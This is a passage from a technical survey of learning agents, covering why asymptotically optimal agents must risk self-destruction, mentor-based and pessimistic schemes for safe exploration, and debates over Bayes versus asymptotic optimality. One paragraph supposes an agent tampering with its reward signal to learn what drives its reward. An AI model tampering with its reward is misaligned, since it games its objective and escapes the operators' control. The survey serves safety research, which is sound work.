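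The second theorem extends this conclusion to weakly optimal agents, but only for situations that occur regularly, meaning they make up a positive fraction of all steps in the long run. This includes a staircase that the robot passes at every tenth step, but not one that it passes only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A weakly optimal agent can ignore opportunities this rare because they don't affect its average gap, so it may avoid their dangers too.

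Agents built for sublinear regret in ergodic processes were already well known to fall into traps if there are any. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, yet it still makes dangerous exploration necessary.

### What "incapacitated" covers

The paper calls an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", because a person or an autopilot without any means of self-destruction would have lost most of its abilities. Even a pen gives a person such a means, a risk that mental hospitals recognize. A chess program, by contrast, loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself. A summary for the Alignment Newsletter, posted in the LessWrong discussion *Curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, concludes that the agent will probably be destroyed, since self-destruction is unlikely to become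 physically impossible.

The formal definition of "inaccessible" is broader than that. Suppose the robot gets better at driving along the edge, so that its nth drive is fatal with probability 1/(n + 1)². If it drives there infinitely often, it has a 50% chance of surviving forever. Destruction is then inaccessible by the definition, because the risk per drive falls below every fixed ε, but the robot can still drive there and still fall. A guard rail on the staircase would also make this fall inaccessible without making the robot less useful. The theorem covers these harmless cases along with real incapacity, and it does not give the probability of either.

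The theorem holds for every event, so it does not require a definition of destruction, and the argument does not depend on the event being dangerous. The agent breaks things for the same reason that it tries every harmless plan, which is that it can never rule out that one more attempt would lead to heaven.

### How strong the assumptions are

The No Heaven assumption is fairly mild. It allows the agent to receive the maximal reward infinitely often, as long as that reward does not fill nearly the whole effective horizon. For example, an agent with γ = 0.99 that receives a reward of 1 on nine steps out of ten and 0 on the tenth never has a value above about 0.90. But some ordinary tasks violate the assumption. An agent that has learned to predict a deterministic sequence perfectly earns 1 at every step. Since no policy could do better, it can stop exploring and remain strongly optimal in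 that environment.

Relaxing the standard to ε-optimality helps only an agent that is already close to this state. With ε = 0.1, the argument about paradise still works as long as the agent's value is below 0.9. According to Cohen, Catt and Hutter, the agents described so far (Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq) try everything whether or not the assumption holds, so they do so even in a real heaven. BayesExp and Inq seek information regardless of reward, and a Thompson agent keeps sampling environments like paradise, as it did with the locked door in the corridor.

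The argument depends much more on the class of environments. It needs a version of paradise for every number of attempts, which the class of all computable environments provides. With a finite class, the tests can end. In the example with gold, silver and plain environments, the optimistic agent pulled lever B four times and then never again. If each of those pulls had carried a 0.1% risk, the total risk would have been about 0.4%.

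One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that in real life he knows the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so he can act optimally without such exhaustive exploration. The coauthor who had posted the paper replied that he was only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

Both are right, but by different standards. A Bayesian can ignore a paradise whose weight is negligible, but an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually do well in every environment in the class, however small its weight. It can ignore an environment only if the class excludes it, which is safe only if the true environment is still in the class. Nobody doubts that environments that break the laws of nature can be excluded, but it is much harder to rule out every environment in which some unfamiliar chemical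 or machine might turn out to be useful.

### When the danger arrives

A theorem about the limit does not specify when something will happen, and the agents differ greatly in how soon they would make 5,000 attempts. If each random burst of Lattimore and Hutter's agent carried a 0.1% risk, the 14 or so bursts in the first million steps would carry a total risk of about 1.4%, and the agent would reach 5,000 bursts only around step 10^2171. An agent that explores at a constant rate of 1% takes 5,000 exploratory actions in its first 500,000 steps. The theorem applies to both agents, but only the second would be in danger within any realistic lifetime.

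Exploration can end much sooner when traps are common and the agent expects them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested agents in 10 × 10 gridworlds where each tile held a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gave a reward of −30 forever. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into traps, even though from the start they gave each unvisited tile a 25% chance of being a trap. The result shows how little a known risk restrains these agents, but not how long they would survive where dangers are rare.

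### The search for a weaker guarantee

In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked why the paper did not conclude that Bayes optimality should be used instead of asymptotic optimality. The coauthor agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent chooses a better compromise between learning and staying safe, but said it would not necessarily choose the right one, because that depends on its prior. He preferred to have a trusted person or system guide the agent into situations where the compromise is less severe.

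The newsletter's summary came with a different proposal, that an agent that has learned a reliable model can explore where it is unsure of the reward but confident that no lasting harm will follow. People do this when they try an unfamiliar dish, unsure whether they will like it but confident that it isn't poisonous. This policy is sensible, and it is compatible with the theorem because it gives up asymptotic optimality. The agent will never find a reward that it can reach only by doing something its model wrongly considers deadly. The policy also depends on the model being right about harm in places the agent has not yet visited.

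Another participant asked for a guarantee that is weaker than asymptotic optimality but does not amount to maximising expected value under a prior. He suggested comparing the agent only with policies too simple to encode the best answer, but he recognised that simple policies can be right by luck. In the two-door example, the simple policy "always go left" is perfect in one of the two environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter instead compare their agent, Mentee, with a mentor who explores on its behalf.

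### Safety and ignorance

A numerical example shows how the two standards differ. An agent earns 0.5 per step and can run a test as often as it likes. Each test has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, which means a reward of 0 forever, but otherwise does not reduce its reward. The prior gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that no test ever leads to heaven, and probability 1/(2n(n+1)) to the hypothesis that the nth test does.

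After n − 1 failures, the next test leads to heaven with probability 1/(n + 1)² if the agent survives it. Heaven would raise the agent's value by 0.5 and destruction would lower it by 0.5, so testing is worthwhile as long as this probability is above roughly 0.1%. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore runs 30 tests, at a total risk of destruction of 3%, and then stops without learning whether the 31st would have led to heaven.

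A strongly optimal agent cannot stop testing after 30 tests or any other number. If there is no heaven, it eventually destroys itself with probability 1. If heaven comes with the 1,000th test, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving to reach it. Strong optimality guarantees that the agent will not overlook a heaven it can still reach, but the agent may destroy itself before reaching one.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a childhood memory. As a boy, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great deal.

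A more pessimistic prior would stop the agent in the example sooner. Suppose it gives even odds to every test being fatal and to every test being harmless. If the tests are harmless, the agent's prospects, including its chance of finding heaven, are worth at most 0.75. The first test is therefore worth at most 0.375, and the agent stays with its 0.5. This keeps it alive if the tests are fatal, but if they are harmless and one of them leads to heaven, it forgoes half of the attainable reward forever. Its experience is the same in both cases, so it never learns whether its caution was justified.

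## Exploring with a mentor or with a pessimistic model

An agent that cannot safely test whether an action is fatal may be able to learn this from a mentor who already knows. Several proposals therefore give up the goal of optimality in every environment and let the agent ask a mentor for help. Most guarantee only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor in the long run, while asking less and less often.

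### Mentee

Mentee, the agent introduced in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, leaves all deliberate exploration to the mentor. At each step, it either lets the mentor choose the action or takes the Bayes-optimal action itself. It has one prior over environments and another over the policies the mentor might follow, both with finite entropy. Its probability of deferring is

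Σ 1/(m²(m+1)) · min{1, η · V_IG/m}.

The sum covers every length m and the m most recent starting times. V_IG is the information Mentee expected, at that starting time, to gain from letting the mentor act for m steps, and η is a constant. With η = 0.1, a mentor action that is expected to yield one bit of information adds 5% to the probability. The rule resembles Inq's, but Inq looks for the most informative plan, whereas Mentee considers only what it would learn from the mentor's behaviour.

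If the effective horizon is bounded, the probability of deferring goes to 0, and Mentee's value is at least the mentor's in the limit, both with probability 1. As with Inq, exploration fades because the supply of information is finite. Mentee's predictions about the mentor's policy become accurate, as do its predictions about its own. Late in its life,

V_μ(Mentee) ≈ V_ξ(Bayes-optimal) ≥ V_ξ(mentor) ≈ V_μ(mentor),

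where the middle step holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value under the mixture.

The result holds even under a dogmatic prior, as long as the prior has finite entropy. If the mentor departs from the fixed policy and receives a reward, Mentee observes that the prior was wrong to predict punishment for departing. But Mentee may never find a reward that the mentor ignores. In the slot machine example, where the unknown arm has a 5% chance of being good and γ = 0.9, Mentee earns 0.5 forever if the mentor never pulls that arm.

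The guarantee also doesn't make Mentee safe when it acts on its own. In the earlier example where each test had a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, the Bayes-optimal agent ran 30 tests. Mentee would run them too, even if the mentor never would. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that poor generalisation could lead Mentee to destroy itself while exploiting.

They tested Mentee in the 10 × 10 gridworlds with traps where Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling had failed. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the other three agents and more than its mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on 6.7% (± 2.5%) of steps. It was slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away, which may have reduced its reward.

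The prior probably helped too. Mentee expected as many traps as the other agents did, and a dispenser gives a reward of at most 1 per step, far less than an agent loses in a trap. A Bayes-optimal agent with these beliefs has no reason to enter an unvisited tile on its own, so Mentee probably entered new tiles mainly when the mentor was in control. The experiment doesn't show how Mentee would do if it expected fewer traps.

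A mentor's mistakes directly endanger the agent. If Mentee kept deferring on 6.7% of steps, the mentor would choose about 670 of its first 10,000 actions. If each of those actions had a 0.1% risk of being a fatal mistake, the agent would have a 49% chance of being destroyed. The theorem would still hold because, like asymptotic optimality, it does not account for losses from past mistakes.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

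Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that is also cautious when it acts on its own. It ranks environments by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds a chosen level β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent inspired this design, which reverses that agent's rule.

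Suppose the unknown arm in the slot machine example has a 95% chance of paying 1 forever and otherwise pays 0. With β = 0.9, the agent considers only the environment where the arm pays 1, so it pulls the arm. With β = 0.97, it must also consider the environment where the arm pays 0. There, trying the arm once is worth 0.45 and staying with the known arm is worth 0.5, so the agent stays, although a Bayes-optimal agent would value trying the unknown arm at 0.97.

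The agent has a mentor because pessimism discourages exploration. At each step, it draws an environment and a mentor policy from its posteriors and calculates the value of that policy in that environment. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is 0. If the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, and the agent is sure that the mentor would always pull the unknown arm, it defers with about 24% probability when β = 0.97.

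As with Mentee, the agent's value is at least the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of deferring goes to 0. This requires a fixed discount factor and true rewards that always stay above some positive minimum. The agent also has a safety guarantee that Mentee lacks. Take any event E that has not yet happened, and let μ_E be an environment that behaves like the true one until E happens and then pays 0 forever. Then

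P(the agent itself causes E for the first time) ≤ (1 − β)/w(μ_E).

As long as the agent considers μ_E, any policy whose next action causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses another policy. If every policy has a worst-case value of 0, it asks the mentor. Until E happens, the agent can't use its experience to distinguish μ_E from the true environment, so μ_E is unlikely to lose most of its weight. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses the same kind of threat to keep AIXI on an arbitrary policy. Here the threat keeps the agent from breaking precedent, and the mentor can show which precedents are safe to break.

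E only has to be detectable by some program within the time and memory limits of the agent's class of environments. Nobody has to define E in advance or recognise it when it happens.

The guarantee can need extreme pessimism. If w(μ_E) is 2^−20, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be within about 10^−8 of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true environment gains weight. If its weight rises to 1/2 and the weight of μ_E rises to 1/2000, β = 0.999995 is enough.

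The theorem applies to every new event, good or bad. An agent with β close to 1 avoids a new medicine for the same reason it avoids a new poison. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever does something the mentor would never do goes to 0.

The agent can still outperform its mentor by choosing better among the mentor's actions. Suppose choosing heads earns a reward of 1, choosing tails earns 0.5, and the mentor picks each with equal probability. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any β, the agent picks heads more than half of the time in the long run. They also expect it to outperform human mentors, because people often miss patterns that the evidence makes 99% certain, and a 99% pessimistic agent could use them. This argument is informal, and they report no experiments. They cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

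Pessimism might also discourage an agent from tampering with its reward signal. A Bayesian agent might tamper to find out whether its reward depends on the signal or on how satisfied its operators are. A pessimistic agent that considers both possibilities would expect little reward from tampering, because tampering would not satisfy the operators. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument only as a plausible motivation.

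The safety theorem makes an exception for actions the mentor chooses, so it doesn't protect against the mentor's mistakes. Those mistakes can also set precedents. If the mentor once drives through a red light without an accident, doing so is no longer unprecedented, so the theorem no longer limits how likely the agent is to do it.

### Delegating to a sane advisor

Kosoy assumes more about the environment and the mentor, whom she calls an advisor, so she can guarantee that the agent approaches the optimal policy and not just the mentor's. The agent has a finite list of N hypotheses, each consisting of a finite-state Markov decision process and a policy for the advisor. In every hypothesis, the advisor must be "ε-sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and in every state takes a long-term optimal action with probability above ε. In a bandit without traps, even an advisor that chooses at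 random can be ε-sane.

The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling with a safety check. It drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in the current state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it delegates to the advisor.

In the two-door example, a sane advisor would choose the left door in one environment and the right door in the other. Neither door passes the check, so the agent delegates. The advisor's choice takes the agent to heaven and reveals which environment it is in.

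Kosoy measures regret with discounted rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This regret is at most on the order of (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, γ = 1 − 10^−8 gives a regret of 0.01 and 100 delegations. Both bounds also grow roughly with N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so ten hypotheses make them more than 30 times as large. The agent has to be tuned to a particular γ in advance.

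The check can fail if the advisor has even a very small chance of entering a trap. It tests only whether the advisor might take an action, so an action that the advisor takes once in a million times can pass. The agent then takes that action if it looks optimal under the hypothesis the agent has drawn.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's check works only where the same states recur. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let an agent apply the mentor's advice to similar situations. At each step, the agent sees an input x, a list of n numbers that describes its situation. Let p(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there, and m(x) the mentor's action. For any two inputs x and y, the mentor's policy must satisfy

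|p(x, m(x)) − p(x, m(y))| ≤ L · distance(x, y),

so what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation. The agent never observes p and learns only from the mentor's answers. Regret here is the mentor's probability of surviving all T steps minus the agent's.

Local generalisation alone is not enough. Suppose x is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range has 10,000 equal sections, each with its own safe action. With L = 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of 0.0025% per step. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Its chance of surviving is then about one in 77,000, while the mentor always survives. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps with a question goes to 0, worst-case regret approaches 1,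 the highest possible value.

The mentor's policy must therefore also come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One example is the class of all rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than d metres", provided the distances do not cluster too tightly. The agent asks the mentor at random times and uses the answers to learn which policies in the class fit. It also asks before taking any action that no earlier answer from a similar situation supports.

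Regret is then of the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions is of the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms. With n = 1 and a million steps, and ignoring constants too, regret is 0.01 and the number of questions is 100,000.

Avoiding catastrophe is not the same as earning reward, and Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could do both without being reset. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues showed that it can, in Markov decision processes with traps and infinitely many states. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and acts separately, so an agent that enters hell while the mentor enters heaven loses almost T units of reward. Both the regret and the number of questions are of the order of

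T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

For n = 1 and a million steps, the agent asks for help roughly 32,000 times. It takes the wrong action about 32 times, always in situations within 0.001 of one where the mentor took that action. With L = 1, each mistake has at most a 0.1% chance of taking the agent somewhere the mentor's action would not have, so the chance that any of the 32 does is at most 3.2%. Even if such a detour lost the agent all its reward, the expected loss would be at most 3.2% of a million steps' reward, or 32,000 units. These figures ignore constants and logarithms.

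The result gets much weaker when a situation takes more numbers to describe. For n = 10, the same formula gives about 530,000 questions in a million steps, and it takes 10^44 steps for the share of steps with a question to fall below 1%. Plaut and colleagues concede that the bound is barely sublinear for large n, and suggest starting with a set of recorded examples. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs perfect measurements of how similar two situations are.

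### How much depends on the mentor

| Proposal | Assumed about the mentor | Guaranteed | Given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Follows a policy from a known countable class, and explores safely | At least the mentor's value from the current history, in the limit; deferral probability goes to 0 | Safety of its own actions; rewards that neither the mentor nor its prior leads it to |
| Pessimistic agent, by Cohen and Hutter | Follows a policy from a known countable class, and avoids catastrophe | The same, and a low probability of causing any given new event itself | New actions that a fairly probable model rates as fatal |
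| Delegative reinforcement learning, by Kosoy | Never enters a trap, and takes an optimal action with a probability above ε | Regret against the optimal policy goes to 0 as γ approaches 1 | Infinite state spaces and infinite lists of hypotheses |
| Avoiding catastrophe, by Plaut and colleagues | Follows a learnable policy that carries over to similar situations | Survives nearly as often as the mentor; share of steps with a question goes to 0 | Any aim besides survival |
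| The 2025 extension, by Plaut and colleagues | The same | Average regret against the mentor goes to 0; share of steps with a question goes to 0 | Any guarantee of doing better than the mentor |

One can object that these proposals only move the problem to the mentor, who has to know what the agent cannot safely find out. Kosoy replies that people already have this knowledge for any task they can do. The difficulty is getting it into an algorithm, and asking a person is easier than writing the knowledge down, because some of it is intuitive.

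Cohen, Catt and Hutter accept that there is no point in letting an untrustworthy mentor do the exploring. The mentor should be a pilot if the task is flying and a surgeon if it is surgery, or could be an existing system that people trust but want to improve on. They would prefer the mentor to veto dangerous actions, if it could reliably recognise them. But a person may never carry out some complicated and deadly series of actions because it would not occur to them, and may still fail to see the danger when a machine begins it. Such a person could therefore be a safe mentor even though they would supervise the machine poorly.

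Plaut and colleagues say that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the application. Their bound also limits how much riskier the agent can be than an imperfect mentor over any given number of steps.

These replies work best where experts already do the job well and the machine has to learn it without causing accidents. The mentor must also be safe wherever the agent hands over control, including in situations the agent created and the mentor would never have entered. For example, a good driver who is handed control of a car that is already skidding may not know how to recover it.

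The replies don't help where nobody knows what is safe, as with an untested chemical. Plaut and colleagues would like agents to learn caution without a mentor, from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, just as someone who survives serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards. Their model does not yet include this kind of learning.

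## Bayes optimality and asymptotic optimality as standards

A mentor's performance gives a learning agent a standard to meet. Without a mentor, theorists have to decide what counts as acting well in an unknown environment, and they disagree. In his 2005 book, Hutter expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, conceded that AIXI was optimal in some senses but that "a convincing notion of optimality is still lacking". In 2016 Leike concluded that asymptotic optimality, which AIXI fails, is the only objective and non-trivial standard for general environments. Ten years later, *From AGI to ASI* still defends AIXI as optimal in the Bayesian sense. Hutter and Orseau are both co-authors, and Orseau had earlier proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal.

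### Expected value under a prior

The main argument for Bayes optimality comes from Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of rational choice. An agent that doesn't know its environment has to weigh a gain in one possible environment against a loss in another, and Savage gives conditions for doing this consistently. For example, if two plans have the same result when it rains, the agent's preference between them should depend only on their results when it stays dry. An agent that meets all the conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected value under some prior.

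Bayes optimality also applies to finite periods, because the value at the first step includes the reward lost to every test and the reward gained from its results. By this measure, a Thompson agent makes a mistake in the example with 100 doors when it ignores the signpost. *From AGI to ASI* states that no agent earns more reward than AIXI on average under the universal prior, though others can earn more in particular environments.

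Savage's conditions do not determine which prior to use. Leike and Hutter showed that if the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy is the uniquely optimal one under some universal prior, so Bayes optimality excludes no behaviour until someone chooses a prior. Their result covers even Thompson sampling with its random numbers fixed in advance.

That choice can reverse the ranking of agents. Suppose AIXI, with its usual universal machine, would begin by pressing a red button. Leike and Hutter add an environment in which pressing the red button first leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment gets a weight of 0.999 and the old mixture gets the remaining 0.001, the result is another universal mixture, and a machine for it needs only about ten extra bits to run the old machine's programs. Under the new mixture, the old AIXI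 scores at most 0.001, any agent that starts with another action scores at least 0.999, and no policy scores in between. An AIXI built on the new mixture would avoid the red button, so each AIXI scores highest under its own mixture.

*From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and that one may question whether an average over all computable worlds is relevant to ours. It suggests training an approximate universal predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources. Such data could refute some dogmatic priors, but not a dogmatic belief about actions that nobody in the data has tried.

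Pareto optimality does not require weighing environments against one another. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is, even one that always pulls the worst arm of a bandit, if the class of environments contains all computable ones. For any policy π and any rival, there is a first history at which the two choose different actions. Some computable environment produces exactly this history, then gives reward 1 forever after π's action and 0 forever after any other. Every rival therefore does worse than π in some environment, so π is Pareto optimal.

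A fixed prior may still not determine what to do when the environment contains a copy of the agent, because agents that maximise expected value can calculate it differently. Meulemans and colleagues discuss two identical agents playing the prisoner's dilemma. In an example with illustrative payoffs, each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do compares 0.6 with 0.2 and cooperates. If it instead treats the two choices as independent, it defects, because defecting gives a higher reward whatever the copy does.

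### Success in the limit

An asymptotically optimal agent has to succeed in every environment in the class, so this standard doesn't require weighting the environments. Thompson sampling uses a prior, but its guarantee holds for any prior that gives every environment in the class a positive weight. Leike and colleagues therefore present Thompson sampling as a Bayesian method that is optimal in an objective sense.

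The prior still affects how long an agent takes to succeed. Under the dogmatic prior that keeps AIXI on a poor arm, a Thompson agent would probably behave like AIXI over any realistic period, although only the Thompson agent is asymptotically optimal.

Leike points out that an agent's behavior over any finite number of steps doesn't affect whether it is asymptotically optimal. A policy that does nothing for its first 10^100 steps and then starts Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. This fits poorly with discounting, which prioritizes the near future. With γ = 0.9, the first 100 steps hold 99.997% of the agent's initial discount weight, and a guarantee about the limit doesn't apply to them. Asymptotic optimality also gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own beliefs, are very likely to lose a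 great deal of reward or be extremely dangerous.

However, the agent recalculates its value at every step, so at step one million it again gives 99.997% of the weight to the next 100 steps. Asymptotic optimality constrains the agent's performance in late periods like this one, but it doesn't limit how much the agent may lose earlier.

By then, an asymptotically optimal agent is also close to Bayes-optimal. The best value under a mixture is at most the posterior average of the best values in the separate environments, so

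V_ξ*(h_t) − V_ξ^π(h_t) ≤ Σ w(ν | h_t) · gap_ν(π),

where gap_ν(π) is again the amount by which π falls short in ν. If π is asymptotically optimal in mean, the expected value of the right-hand side goes to 0. The policy π therefore ends up acting almost Bayes-optimally from the histories it reaches, as Kim and Lee showed for the ε-version. The converse is false, as AIXI shows. A Bayesian who took over from a Thompson agent late in its life would change little, and would object mainly to the reward it had given up and the risks it had taken to get there.

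### Agreement and conflict in numbers

Thompson sampling can come very close to Bayes optimality if ξ is itself one of the environments, as it is in AIXI's class. Leike and colleagues do this by giving ξ a prior weight close to 1. If ξ gets an extra weight of 0.99 and the old prior is scaled down to a total of 0.01, the new mixture is 0.99ξ + 0.01ξ = ξ, so the agent's predictions don't change and the extra weight stays at 0.99 whatever the agent observes. Each draw therefore picks ξ with probability at least 0.99, and the agent then follows the optimal policy for ξ, which is the Bayes-optimal policy. With γ = 0.9 and draws that last 29 steps, the agent's initial value under the mixture is at most about 0.011 below the optimum. The agent is still asymptotically optimal in mean, because every environment has a positive weight.

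However, the agent then waits longer before exploring. In the slot machine example, the extra weight on ξ raises the average number of draws before the agent tries the unknown arm from 20 to 2,000, or about 58,000 steps. More weight on ξ would bring the agent's initial value even closer to the optimum but delay the test further. If a failed test breaks the machine, the extra weight only postpones the damage.

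In another example by Leike and colleagues, Thompson sampling does far worse than a Bayes-optimal agent. The bandit has n + 1 arms. Arm 1 always pays 1 − ε, one of the other arms always pays 1, and the rest pay 0. The agent knows all this except which arm pays 1, and its prior gives the n possibilities equal probability.

Let n = 100 and ε = 0.01. Over 100 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls arm 1 every time and loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 unit of reward compared with an agent that knows the best arm. The Thompson agent never pulls arm 1, because another arm is better in each of the 100 environments. It tries the other arms until it finds the right one, and loses about 50 units over an average of about 50 failed pulls. This assumes that it draws a new environment after every pull. If it commits to each draw for 29 steps, it makes four draws and loses about 98 units.

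Over a longer period, the Bayes-optimal agent can lose more than the Thompson agent that redraws after every pull. With γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent stays on arm 1 and loses 0.01 at every step, so its total loss exceeds the Thompson agent's after about 5,000 steps. After a million steps, it has lost 10,000 and the Thompson agent has lost 50. But a Bayes-optimal agent that maximised its total reward over a million steps would also search for the best arm. A long enough horizon therefore removes the conflict in this example, but not the conflict over the slot machine that breaks after a failed test.

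### Standards in between

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI from rewards to more general goals, remarks that objective guarantees for universal agents are difficult to prove because these agents cannot rely on common simplifying assumptions. Several intermediate standards restore some assumption about the environment, the class or the prior.

Regret includes past losses and does not discount later ones. It is also less strict about rare mistakes than optimality in mean. With geometric discounting, the policy that pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is not optimal in mean, but its regret after a million steps is only 20. But the regret theorem for recoverable environments gives no rate, and the sample-complexity bounds for restricted classes can count a fatal mistake as a single error.

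Bayesian regret averages the regret over the prior:

Σ w(ν) · R_m(π, ν).

In each environment, the reward of the best informed policy doesn't depend on π, so the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret is the one with the highest expected total reward. This is the Bayes-optimal policy for a lifetime of m steps. In learnable classes, where some policy has sublinear regret in every environment, the Bayes-optimal policy's regret also grows sublinearly with m. Its average regret is no higher than the other policy's, and its regret in the true environment μ is at most its average regret divided by w(μ). In the example with 101 arms, trying the unknown arms one by one has an average regret of about 50, so the Bayes-optimal policy for a million steps has a regret of at most about 5,000 in each environment, or 0.5% of the steps.

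If the class contains traps, Bayesian regret can grow linearly for every policy. In the two-door example, suppose the left door leads to heaven with probability 0.9. Going left is the better choice, but its Bayesian regret is 0.1m, because regret is measured against an agent that already knows which door leads to heaven.

A weaker comparison sorts the environments into groups and uses a reference agent that knows only which group contains the true environment. In the earlier example with a door that hides treasure or a pit, the treasure and pit environments could form one group and the poor environment another. For the first group, the reference agent gives the treasure a probability of 20%, so it waits and earns 0.6 per step. An agent that always waits has no regret by this measure, although it earns 0.4 less per step than an agent that knows about the treasure.

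If every environment forms its own group, this measure is ordinary Bayesian regret. If all environments are in one group, the reference agent is the Bayes-optimal agent. The groups could separate general rules, which an agent can learn, from details such as which door is which. But someone has to choose the groups, and the prior still determines what the reference agent does within each one.

Another option is to constrain the prior. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) argues that the problem of induction is essentially solved, but lists how to formally identify "natural" Turing machines as an open question. Leike and Hutter mention a symmetry condition, which they credit to Shane Legg and Joel Veness, under which a policy that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. One way to meet this condition is to give every environment the same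 weight as a counterpart that gives a reward of 1 − r whenever the original gives r.

This symmetry weakens a dogmatic prior. If an environment punishes every departure from a policy, its twin rewards every departure, so departing is worth about 1/2 instead of almost nothing as long as the agent can't tell the two apart. But symmetry doesn't exclude dogmatic priors, because a dogmatic environment could also give a reward of 1 at the first step, whatever the agent does. Its twin then gives 0 at that step, so a first reward of 1 rules out the twin, and the agent again expects to lose all future reward if it departs.
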